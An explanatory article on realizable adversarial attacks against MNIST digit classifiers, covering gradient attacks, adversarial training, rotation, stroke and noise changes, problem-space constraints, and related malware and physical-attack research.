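# Realizable adversarial attacks on digit classifiers: rotation, stroke thickness and noise

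## Digit classifiers and adversarial examples

A digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. A standard use is sorting letters by postal code. A good classifier makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred on ordinary test images, but its accuracy can collapse on images that someone has deliberately altered, even when a person would still read the digit correctly. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. They usually create adversarial examples by changing an image's pixel values directly, but some alterations can be made physically, by tilting the page, pressing harder with the pen or scanning badly. An attack is realizable if the attacker can produce the resulting object and deliver it to the classifier.

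### The MNIST images

Nearly all the experiments use MNIST, a public dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28×28 pixels in greyscale with a label from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so the three researchers mixed the two collections in equal parts. They also used different writers for the training and test sets.

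They then scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box without changing its proportions, which smoothed the edges and turned the black-and-white scans into greyscale images. Finally, they placed the box in the 28×28 field with the ink's centre of mass in the middle. These steps remove most of the variation in size and position but not in slant, which was a known source of error from the start. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list, straightening the digits first cut the error of a simple linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%.

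Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost steps used to process the MNIST digits and found a rounding error that puts the average centre of mass half a pixel from the true centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. They also found that students wrote roughly the first half of the test set and that 48 Census employees wrote the second, cleaner half (the original documentation gives the reverse order). An experiment that attacks only the first thousand test images therefore probably uses the messier handwriting.

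Each pixel in the files has a value from 0 to 255 (full ink). Attack papers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, where a change of 0.3 is about 76 grey steps.

### What the classifier computes

The classifier receives 784 numbers, one per pixel. A linear model on these numbers classifies about 90% of test images correctly, and convolutional networks exceed 99%, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A convolutional network slides small filters, typically a few pixels wide, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, credit pooling with much of these networks' tolerance to small geometric changes. Pooling helps most directly with shifts, because a stroke that moves by one pixel often stays in the same neighbourhood.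 The standard design has no comparable mechanism for rotation.

The last layer produces ten scores u₀ to u₉, and a function called softmax turns them into ten probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₀) + exp(u₁) + … + exp(u₉))

The class with the largest probability is the answer. The ten values always add up to 1, so a plain classifier cannot output "this is not a digit". Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) point out in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* that the exponential also tends to inflate the winning probability. When the image is unlike the training data, a probability of 0.99 is weak evidence that the answer is right.

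The loss measures how badly the network did on one labelled image. It is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, at p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss over the training images. To cause a misclassification, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

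Even old networks classify unaltered digits well. Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5, a convolutional design from the 1990s, and measured error rates of 0.82% on the standard test set and 1.08% on the 50,000 additional test digits they had recovered. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 1%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 percentage points. A difference of a tenth of a point between two networks' accuracies is therefore hard to interpret, but the attacks below change accuracy by tens of points.

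### Adversarial examples and distance

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x and a classifier C, it is an image x′ that looks similar to x and for which C(x′) differs from C(x). Defining "looks similar" rigorously would require formalizing human perception, so researchers have conventionally counted x′ as similar if the Lp norm of the change x′ − x is at most some small number ε.

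Three of these norms are very common. Suppose an "image" has three pixels, (0, 1, 0), representing a thin stroke through the middle. Smearing some of the ink to the left could change it to (0.3, 0.6, 0), while shifting the stroke one pixel to the right would change it to (0, 0, 1).

| Norm | What it measures | Retouched: change (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Shifted: change (0, −1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
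| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 1 |

The shifted stroke is still the same stroke, but its L∞ distance from the original is the largest possible. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a real image by one pixel likewise produces a large L2 distance but no visible difference. A small norm is a fair sign that two images look alike, but a large norm is poor evidence that they look different. Most changes that a pen or scanner makes to a digit have a large norm.

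The appropriate size of ε depends on the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an L∞ bound of 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that the pixels are nearly binary, "ink" or "no ink", so people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Most later work used 0.3. A bound above 0.5 is meaningless because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

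### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is still the simplest pixel-norm attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓ L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method uses only the gradient's sign, brightening pixels by ε where that raises the loss and darkening pixels by ε where darkening raises it. In practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

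A single small step works because there are so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction changes the score by 784 × 0.25 × 0.01, or about 2. If this is a softmax score, that change multiplies the odds between two classes by about 7. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less on average because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. At ε = 0.25, their attack made a maxout network (a neural network design of the period) misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

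Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

After each step of size α, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, starting from a random point inside the permitted range. When they restarted PGD from many such points, it ended at different images with very similar loss. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The evidence is experimental, and they did not rule out isolated images with higher loss that gradient steps fail to reach.

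### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked versions of its own training images. At each step the trainer attacks a batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-attacked images equal weight in training, and the maxout network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, and 86.2% of the FGSM images still fooled the network. Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the attacker picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss and the trainer picks the weights that minimize this worst-case loss. In their experiments, robustness depended on the strength of the attack used in training. At large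 ε, a network trained against FGSM resisted FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Their network trained against PGD reached 98.8% accuracy on clean MNIST images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran at ε = 0.3. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, the weaker attack.

### What the attacker has access to

FGSM and PGD both need ∇ₓ L, and computing it requires the network's weights. A white-box attacker has these weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or in the strictest version knows nothing about the network. An attacker without the gradients can train a similar network, attack that one, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer to the original. Transfer attacks were much weaker against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced accuracy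 to 89.3% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 95.7% when it used those of an independently trained copy.

Someone who mails a letter is unlikely to have the weights of the sorting machine's digit classifier, so attacks that don't need them are more relevant in realizable settings. Engstrom and colleagues note that a search over rotation angles and shifts can work this way, since the attacker only has to try settings and look at the classifier's outputs.

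Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular one, such as 0 for an image of a 4.

### Two ways to count

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attacker applies the worst permitted change it can find. It therefore depends on how hard the attacker searches. For the PGD-trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, all with the same ε. The true worst-case accuracy is no higher than any of these figures.

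Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified. It converts to accuracy under attack once the denominator is clear. For an untargeted attack on the whole test set, where the attacker may also leave an image unchanged:

success rate over all images = 1 − accuracy under attack

success rate over images that were right at first = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

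Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard MNIST network on 10,000 images. It classified 9,931 (99.31%) correctly before the attack and 2,602 (26.02%) after an attacker had tried every combination on a fixed grid of small rotations and shifts, including no change. The attacker therefore fooled the network on 7,329 images. The attack's success rate is 73.80% over the images that were classified correctly at first, and 73.98% over all images, which counts the 69 original errors as successes.

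The two formulas give nearly the same success rate on MNIST because clean accuracy is close to 100%. They differ more on harder data. In the same experiment on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 75.96% to 31.42%, a success rate of 68.6% by the first formula and 58.6% by the second. Accuracy can't be converted into a success rate for targeted attacks, because a 4 classified as a 9 when the attacker wanted a 0 counts as an error for the classifier but not as a success for the attacker.

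### A tilted 1

A classifier can misclassify MNIST digits that no attacker has altered. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits*, a 2023 paper, proposes a network for the dataset and lists test images that the network got wrong because the writer had tilted the digit, including an 8 classified as 0 and a 4 classified as 9.

Several groups have rotated an MNIST 1 and recorded LeNet's output. In Sensoy and colleagues' test, LeNet classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, both with high probability. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a high-confidence 7 between 70 and 100 degrees, then a 5. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020), a slight rotation lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 74%, and at 90 degrees the network classified the digit as a 7, again with 99%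 confidence. The wrong answers vary from one trained network to the next. A person might also hesitate at such angles, since a 1 on its side is just a horizontal line.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) reported the earliest of these experiments in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They gave LeNet twelve images of the same 1, each rotated slightly further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. Making the images did not require computing gradients or choosing individual pixels to change.

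## What makes an adversarial example realizable

In those experiments, a program rotated the 1s by changing their pixel values. Whether someone could produce the same values by tilting a sheet of paper depends on the pen, the scanner and the software that crops, scales and centres each digit. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to reason about this. The paper focuses mainly on Android malware, where the attacker must deliver a working program rather than a list of numbers, but its definitions also cover images.

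### From objects to vectors

The problem space Z contains the objects an attacker can alter, and the feature space X contains the vectors a classifier receives. A feature mapping φ converts each object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). If z is an MNIST image file, φ only reads the 784 pixel values and divides them by 255. If z is a digit on paper, φ also includes scanning, cropping and scaling. For the Android malware classifier DREBIN, φ assigns a 1 or a 0 to each of thousands of permissions, web addresses and code components, depending on whether the app contains it.

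A pixel-norm attack works in X and finds a change δ that makes the classifier get x + δ wrong. To use this result, the attacker needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Finding one is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. If φ is invertible, the attacker can compute z′ directly. If φ is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can backpropagate through φ to adjust the object itself. Neither method usually works for software. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading Android malware detectors, explains why: turning a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, and turning one from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

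Scanning isn't invertible either. Many different sheets of paper give the same 784 pixel values, and most sets of 784 values don't correspond to anything a person could write.

### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on an object z as a sequence T of transformations, each of which turns one object into another. The result, T(z), must satisfy four constraints.

The available transformations, 𝒯, are the changes the attacker can make. Someone attacking a Windows malware detector might only be able to append bytes to the end of a program. Someone with a pen can add ink to a finished digit but can't remove it.

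Preserved semantics means that the modified object still serves its purpose. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint through a set of tests, Υ, that must give the same result for the original object z and its modified version T(z). *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) builds the requirement into the attack as Sem(x) = Sem(x_adv). For a digit, the corresponding test is whether people still read it as the same number.

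Plausibility, Π, means that the object looks normal to someone who inspects it. Software can rarely judge this, so researchers often run user studies.

An attack is robust to preprocessing if ordinary processing steps before the classifier don't destroy it. Formally, this requires A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ, the set of these steps.

The four requirements form the set Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}, and T(z) ⊨ Γ means that T(z) satisfies all of them. They determine a set of constraints Ω on feature vectors, such as "pixel values lie between 0 and 255" or "features may be added but not removed". Γ is at least as strict as Ω, because some requirements on an object can't be expressed as constraints on its feature vector.

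Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, counts only the first three as mandatory. He adds that a strong attack should survive changes in preprocessing and should not rely on a "semantic gap", a difference between what the classifier reads and what the real application uses. For example, an attacker can insert content between a PDF file's reference table and its trailer, where a classifier extracts features from it but a PDF reader ignores it. Such attacks stop working once the defender fixes the feature extraction.

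### Side effects and search

Changing an object to alter one feature often alters others. Adding a function call to an app may require valid parameters and imported libraries, and these switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the additional changes side-effect features, η, so that the vector the attacker really gets is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where δ* is the change the attacker wanted. The side effects follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack.

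In handwriting, too, changing one stroke can alter pixels elsewhere in the image. Suppose a writer wants to brighten a few pixels below a 7 and extends the downstroke until the digit is 25% taller. Software that fits every digit into a 20×20 box, as in the preparation of MNIST, then shrinks the whole 7 to 80% of its former size and recentres it, which changes the edge of every stroke.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the projection step in numerical optimization. PGD projects onto a simple box around the original image, but the region of valid programs usually has no formula. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) approximate the valid region for tabular data by mining rules from a dataset. They attack the feature vector, then project the result onto the set of vectors that satisfy the rules. In their example, an attack on a phishing detector produces a vector for an impossible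 web page, on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. When they tried to turn adversarial vectors into real phishing pages, the vectors that satisfied their mined rules worked more often than those from earlier methods.

The complete problem-space attack is a constrained search:

minimize f_t(φ(T(z))) over T ∈ 𝒯, subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

with f_t(x) = max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x) − h_t(x), where hᵢ is the classifier's score for class i. This quantity is negative exactly when the target class t has the highest score. A gradient-driven search looks for transformations that follow the gradient in X. A problem-driven search changes the object, looks at the classifier's output and keeps what works; trying a list of rotation angles is a very small search of this kind.

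For their Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never runs. They estimated the side effects of each piece beforehand by inserting it into a nearly empty app. The attack evaded DREBIN and a hardened version of it with every malware sample for which the insertion tool worked, but the tool failed on 10.5% to 26.7% of samples, depending on the setting. The hardened classifier forced the attacker to change more features, but this hardly affected the statistics of the finished apps. Counting changed features had therefore overestimated how much protection the hardening gave.

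### When a realizable attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove one necessary and one sufficient condition. The necessary condition is that an attack exists in the feature space:

if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f_t(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω has f_t(x + δ) < 0

Suppose a transformed object T(z) satisfies Γ and fools the classifier, and let δ = φ(T(z)) − x. Then δ satisfies the weaker constraints Ω, and x + δ is the vector that the classifier got wrong. A defender who could show that no such δ exists would therefore have ruled out every realizable attack, provided that Ω contains every change a real transformation can cause. The usual pixel-norm bound on MNIST doesn't meet this condition. A proof that no L∞ change of up to 0.3 fools a network doesn't rule out an attack that uses a small rotation, which can change some pixels by almost 1.

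The sufficient condition adds a requirement about what the attacker can build:

some δ* ⊨ Ω has f_t(x + δ*) < 0, and for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

If both parts hold, the attacker computes δ* with an ordinary feature-space attack and then applies the transformation that produces exactly x + δ*, so η = 0. The attack needs a transformation only for δ*. Pierazzi and colleagues require one for every δ because an attacker may not know how to reach a particular vector directly, but can reach any vector by changing one feature at a time. An attacker who can change only some features this way can restrict the search to those.

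In many real cases, a feature-space attack exists, but the attacker can't reach most feature vectors. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given malware sample can then have no working variants for any algorithm to find. A failed search doesn't show whether no variant exists or the search was too weak. Rotation has only one setting, so testing closely spaced angles can nearly settle the question, but no comparable search is practical for a program with thousands of possible edits.

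### An uploaded file and a sheet of paper

An attacker who can upload a 28×28 image file can set every pixel, limited only by rounding to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding changes each value by at most half a grey step, or about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible next to a bound of ε = 0.3. The sufficient condition therefore holds in almost every case where a pixel-norm attack exists, and problem space and feature space are nearly the same. If the service accepts larger images and shrinks them by averaging, the attacker can replace each pixel with a square block of the same grey.

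An attacker working on paper has much less control over individual pixels. If a digit is 10 mm tall and fills a 20-pixel box, one pixel covers 0.5 mm, roughly the width of a ballpoint line. Nobody can reliably make one spot of that size 30% darker and the next 30% lighter. The attacker can tilt the digit, press harder or scan the page badly, but each of these changes affects the whole digit and can be varied in only a few ways.

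| Constraint | Rotation | Stroke thickness | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available transformations | Tilt the page or write at a slant | Change the pen or the pressure; a finished digit can only get thicker | Use dirty glass, a faint copy or a bad scanner setting; chance decides the individual pixels |
| Preserved semantics | Fails for a 6 turned by 180°, which reads as a 9 | Fails when ink fills the loops of a 6, 8 or 9, or when thin strokes break up | Fails when the strokes are no longer visible |
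| Plausibility | Slanted writing is common; one sideways digit in an upright number is odd | Ballpoints and felt-tip pens are both ordinary | Poor scans are ordinary, though a clerk may ask for a new one |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Deskewing removes part of the tilt | Thinning all strokes to a standard width removes most of the effect | Smoothing or thresholding removes much of the noise |

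Noise chosen pixel by pixel to fool the network is a pixel-norm attack and needs access to the image file. Scanner noise is random, so the attacker can only choose its type and strength, or scan again and hope for a better result.

It also matters whether the attacker can reverse a change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) writes P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′, and uses detectors whose score never falls along this order. Malware that such a detector flags therefore stays flagged after any change the attacker can make. Adding ink to a finished digit is similarly one-way, but the attacker can always turn a rotated page back. For rotation, the same approach would therefore require equal scores at every angle, and the classifier could hardly tell a 6 from a 9.

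### What preprocessing undoes

The centring step in the preparation of MNIST undoes shifts. If the pixel at position r has the value p(r), the digit's centre of mass is

c = Σ p(r)·r / Σ p(r)

Shifting the digit by s moves c by s, and centring then moves everything back by s. For example, a stroke shifted from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) returns to (0, 1, 0). A system that centres its input therefore gives the classifier the same image wherever the writer puts the digit, apart from small interpolation errors for fractions of a pixel. Researchers who shift MNIST images do so after the centring, so their results apply to systems that centre digits badly or not at all, and to attackers who can upload the finished image.

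Centring can also help an attacker. A blot with a fifth as much ink as the digit, 6 pixels to the right of the digit's centre, pulls the centre of mass 1 pixel to the right. The software then moves the digit 1 pixel to the left.

Deskewing straightens slanted digits. A common version measures positions from the centre of mass, with x horizontal and y vertical, computes

α = Σ p·x·y / Σ p·y²

and moves each pixel sideways to x′ = x − αy. For a thin vertical stroke tilted by an angle θ, α equals tan θ, and the stroke returns to vertical. It ends up slightly short, which scaling to the standard box corrects. This would undo nearly all of the tilt of a plain 1.

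Deskewing removes less of the tilt from wider digits. If an upright digit's ink spreads twice as far vertically as horizontally (in standard deviations), tilting it by 30° gives an α of 0.40, compared with 0.58 for a thin stroke. After deskewing, the digit's vertical strokes are still 10° from vertical, and horizontal strokes, such as the top of a 7, are still 25° from level, because this method moves ink only sideways. If the ink spreads equally in both directions, α is 0 at every angle and deskewing does nothing. Software that straightens a whole page by its printed lines would fully correct a tilted page but would not correct slanted handwriting.

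The standard MNIST files are not deskewed, so an attack that rotates them is realistic for a system that doesn't deskew its input, but overestimates the attack's success against one that does. The same photographed digit can be a realizable adversarial example against one system and harmless to another that uses the same network.

The formal condition A(T(z)) = T(z) is too strict for images. JPEG compression changes a little of almost every image, including ones that nobody has attacked, so hardly any image would pass. Pierazzi and colleagues don't apply it literally themselves. Their table of earlier attacks lists an audio attack as robust to MP3 compression, which alters the signal. What matters to the attacker is whether the classifier still gives the wrong answer after preprocessing:

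f_t(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0 for every A in Λ

Quiring defines the attack so that each object is scored only after preprocessing. He also studies image-scaling attacks, which make a different picture appear when software shrinks the image. These attacks work regardless of which classifier is used afterwards.

Preprocessing is a central difficulty in recent work on larger images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes pixel-space attacks as sensitive to resizing, cropping and interpolation. Face recognition systems first detect and crop the face, and an attacker may not know which detector a system uses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) added matching image transformations to the computation of several attacks. The attacks then transferred better across face detectors, with almost no change in visible distortion. When the attacker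 already knew the right detector, the transformations made the attacks slightly weaker but did not reduce their success rate.

### Malware, stickers and natural transformations

Researchers use "realizable" in several ways. In security research it usually means that the attack produces a working file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests whether training against changes to feature vectors protects PDF malware classifiers from attacks on the files themselves. The main attack program, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. The table shows the share of 100 malicious PDFs for which EvadeML found no version that evaded the classifier.

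| Classifier | Original | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 (document structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (document structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (content, real-valued features) | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B (content, binary features) | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Feature-space training was enough for the classifiers that use content but left a large gap for those that use structure. To close it, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. A typical example is the PDF entry that runs a script when the file opens. When the simulated attacker wasn't allowed to change these features, feature-space training became effective for the structure-based detectors too. Conserved features aren't necessarily the ones that best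 separate malware from harmless files. A missing author name, for example, may be a strong sign of malware just because attackers don't bother to add one, which they could easily do.

To stay readable, a digit must keep its arrangement of strokes, such as the closed loop at the bottom of a 6. No short list of the 784 input pixels captures that arrangement, since a small shift can change any pixel and leave the digit readable.

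Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found similarly mixed results. Training on unrealistic examples protected a botnet detector against realistic attacks, but brought little or no benefit for text and malware classifiers. It helped when the unrealistic attacks moved examples in similar directions and about as far as the realistic ones. Speed explains much of the appeal of unrealistic attacks, since the realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example. Malware research still uses attacks on feature vectors. For example, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) defines evasion as a norm-bounded change to a vector of 30 features. The result must be a valid vector, but a program with those features need not exist.

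In computer vision, "physically realizable" usually refers to changes to an object in front of a camera. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, require that an attack be physically possible, look unsuspicious and fool a modern network. They studied glasses frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs and patterned patches, simulating them all on digital images instead of printing them. They regard the simulated attacker as slightly stronger than a real one, who also has to deal with printing and changing viewpoints.

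Networks with pixel-norm adversarial training, a standard defence, fell below 40% accuracy against strong versions of the glasses attack. Wu and colleagues then trained networks against a simple stand-in for all such attacks, in which the attacker slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position with the highest loss, then runs PGD on the pixels inside it. Against the stop-sign stickers, the resulting network kept over 90% accuracy, while the best pixel-norm training stayed below 50%. The test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap is more than 40 points.

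Rotation, blur and changes of contrast are natural transformations, another group that occurs without an attacker. Wu and colleagues call them "physically realistic" and leave them out of their study. These transformations cover no part of the digit and need no printed pattern. They become attacks when someone chooses an angle, blur level or contrast because it makes the classifier fail.

### What real attackers would do

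The case for studying such changes comes largely from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that a defence proposed for security reasons should start from what real attackers want and can do, and they listed five possibilities. The attacker may have to make an undetectable change, preserve the content of a given input, produce something that doesn't look suspicious, deliver some required content in any form, or face no restriction. Most defence papers of the time gave the attacker a random test image and a small norm bound, which is closest to requiring an undetectable change. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system where an attacker would need to meet that requirement. Like Xiao and colleagues, they considered the norm a bad measure of visible change.

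Someone addressing an envelope whose postcode contains a 4 must write a 4, but any readable 4 will do. Experiments that rotate a fixed MNIST image therefore give the attacker less freedom than a writer, who can also choose the digit's shape.

Attackers may also have easier options. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, takes less skill than designing stickers to make a classifier misread it. Another proposed attack was to write a cheque so that a bank's classifier reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that cheque fraud already works without fooling a classifier, and that the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller sees that the amount doesn't match the image. The objection applies to most digit classifiers whose output a person may later check.

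To show how narrow the usual rules are, they attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest defence under the L∞ bound. They let the attacker change any background pixel, meaning one more than 2 pixels (horizontal plus vertical steps) from every pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits stayed readable, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random position and angle. It needed no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was 6. Anyone could do this with a pen and a ruler, but a row of crossed-out digits would look unusual.

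Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier, so they conclude that the lower accuracy should count as a loss of security. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the same paper. He argued that ordinary test sets don't necessarily reflect the conditions a system will meet, and that an error attackers can find and repeat reliably may matter more than a larger number of scattered ones. He would weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a particular defended network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

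## How to tell that the digit is still the same

Suppose an attacker turns a 6 upside down and the classifier answers 9. A program that compares this answer with the label stored in MNIST records a successful attack, but the classifier is right, because anyone looking at the image would also read a 9. A success rate therefore means little until someone has checked that the altered images still show the original digits.

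### The labelling oracle

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the correct label through a labelling oracle, O. It gives every possible image the digit that people would see in it, or the symbol ⊥ if they would see no digit. An attack that turns the image x into x′ then succeeds against a classifier f if

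f(x) = O(x), O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

An unreadable image, with O(x′) = ⊥, doesn't count as a successful attack because it has no correct label. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the correct label as the one people choose most often. It also requires the original image to have exactly one correct label. Otherwise an attacker could start with an ambiguous digit that could be read as a 4 or a 9 and claim success when the classifier switches between the two acceptable labels.

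People can't check every image that an attack tries, so researchers replace the oracle with a small pixel norm, a limited range of transformation settings or a panel of human judges. The table applies each substitute to five hard cases.

| Altered digit | L∞ change of at most 0.3 | Limited settings | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 turned by 180° | Outside the bound, but so is a 6 turned by 15° | Outside a 30° limit | See a 9 |
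| 1 with a flag at the top, tilted right | Outside the bound | Inside a 30° limit at many angles that resemble a 7 | May split between 1 and 7 |
| 6 whose loop has filled with ink | Outside the bound | Depends on the size of the loop | May see a 6 or a blot |
| 8 whose left side has broken up through thinning | Outside the bound if the strokes were dark | Depends on the original stroke width | May see a 3 |
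| Digit hidden by noise | Can be inside the bound if the strokes have values below 0.6 | Depends on how dark the strokes were | See no digit, if the form allows that answer |

The tilted 1 is hard to judge because a 1 and a 7 have nearly the same parts. As the 1 leans to the right, its stem takes on the slant of a 7 and its flag turns toward horizontal, like the 7's bar.

### What a norm misses

The L∞ bound excludes most of the harmful changes in the table, but only because it excludes nearly every change a pen can make. Other norms have different weaknesses; under L2, for example, a harmful change and a harmless one can be the same size. Filling a six-pixel hole in the loop of a 6 with full ink gives an L2 change of √6, or about 2.45. Greying 600 background pixels by 0.1 gives the same distance, since 600 × 0.1² = 6, but leaves the digit easy to read.

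A better distance won't easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. With such a distance, one example of each class would be enough to classify digits perfectly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would make the distance unnecessary.

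### Limits on the settings

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST, to keep the altered images visually similar to the originals. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) suggests 30° as an empirical limit for digits, and points out that a 1 turned by 90° becomes the Chinese character for "one". Tramèr and colleagues treated rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and resizing of up to 50% as harmless. They used human judges to verify this assumption; without such a check, a limit is only a guess about what people can read.

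The same rotation limit can't suit every digit equally well. Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations*, expect the natural tilt of a handwritten 3 to stay within about 40° of upright, while an idealized 8 looks the same after half a turn. The methods tested in *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) grouped 6s and 9s poorly when digits could be turned by any angle, and removing the 9s raised accuracy considerably. For reflection, *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) counts only 0, 1 and 8 as having no fixed left-right orientation.

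Software can estimate a separate rotation range for each digit. *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) describes an MNIST variant in which 0s are not rotated, 1s are rotated by up to 18° either way, 2s by up to 36°, and so on. A network recovered such ranges from the images. These estimates show how far the digits in a dataset have been turned, but not whether people could still read them at a larger angle.

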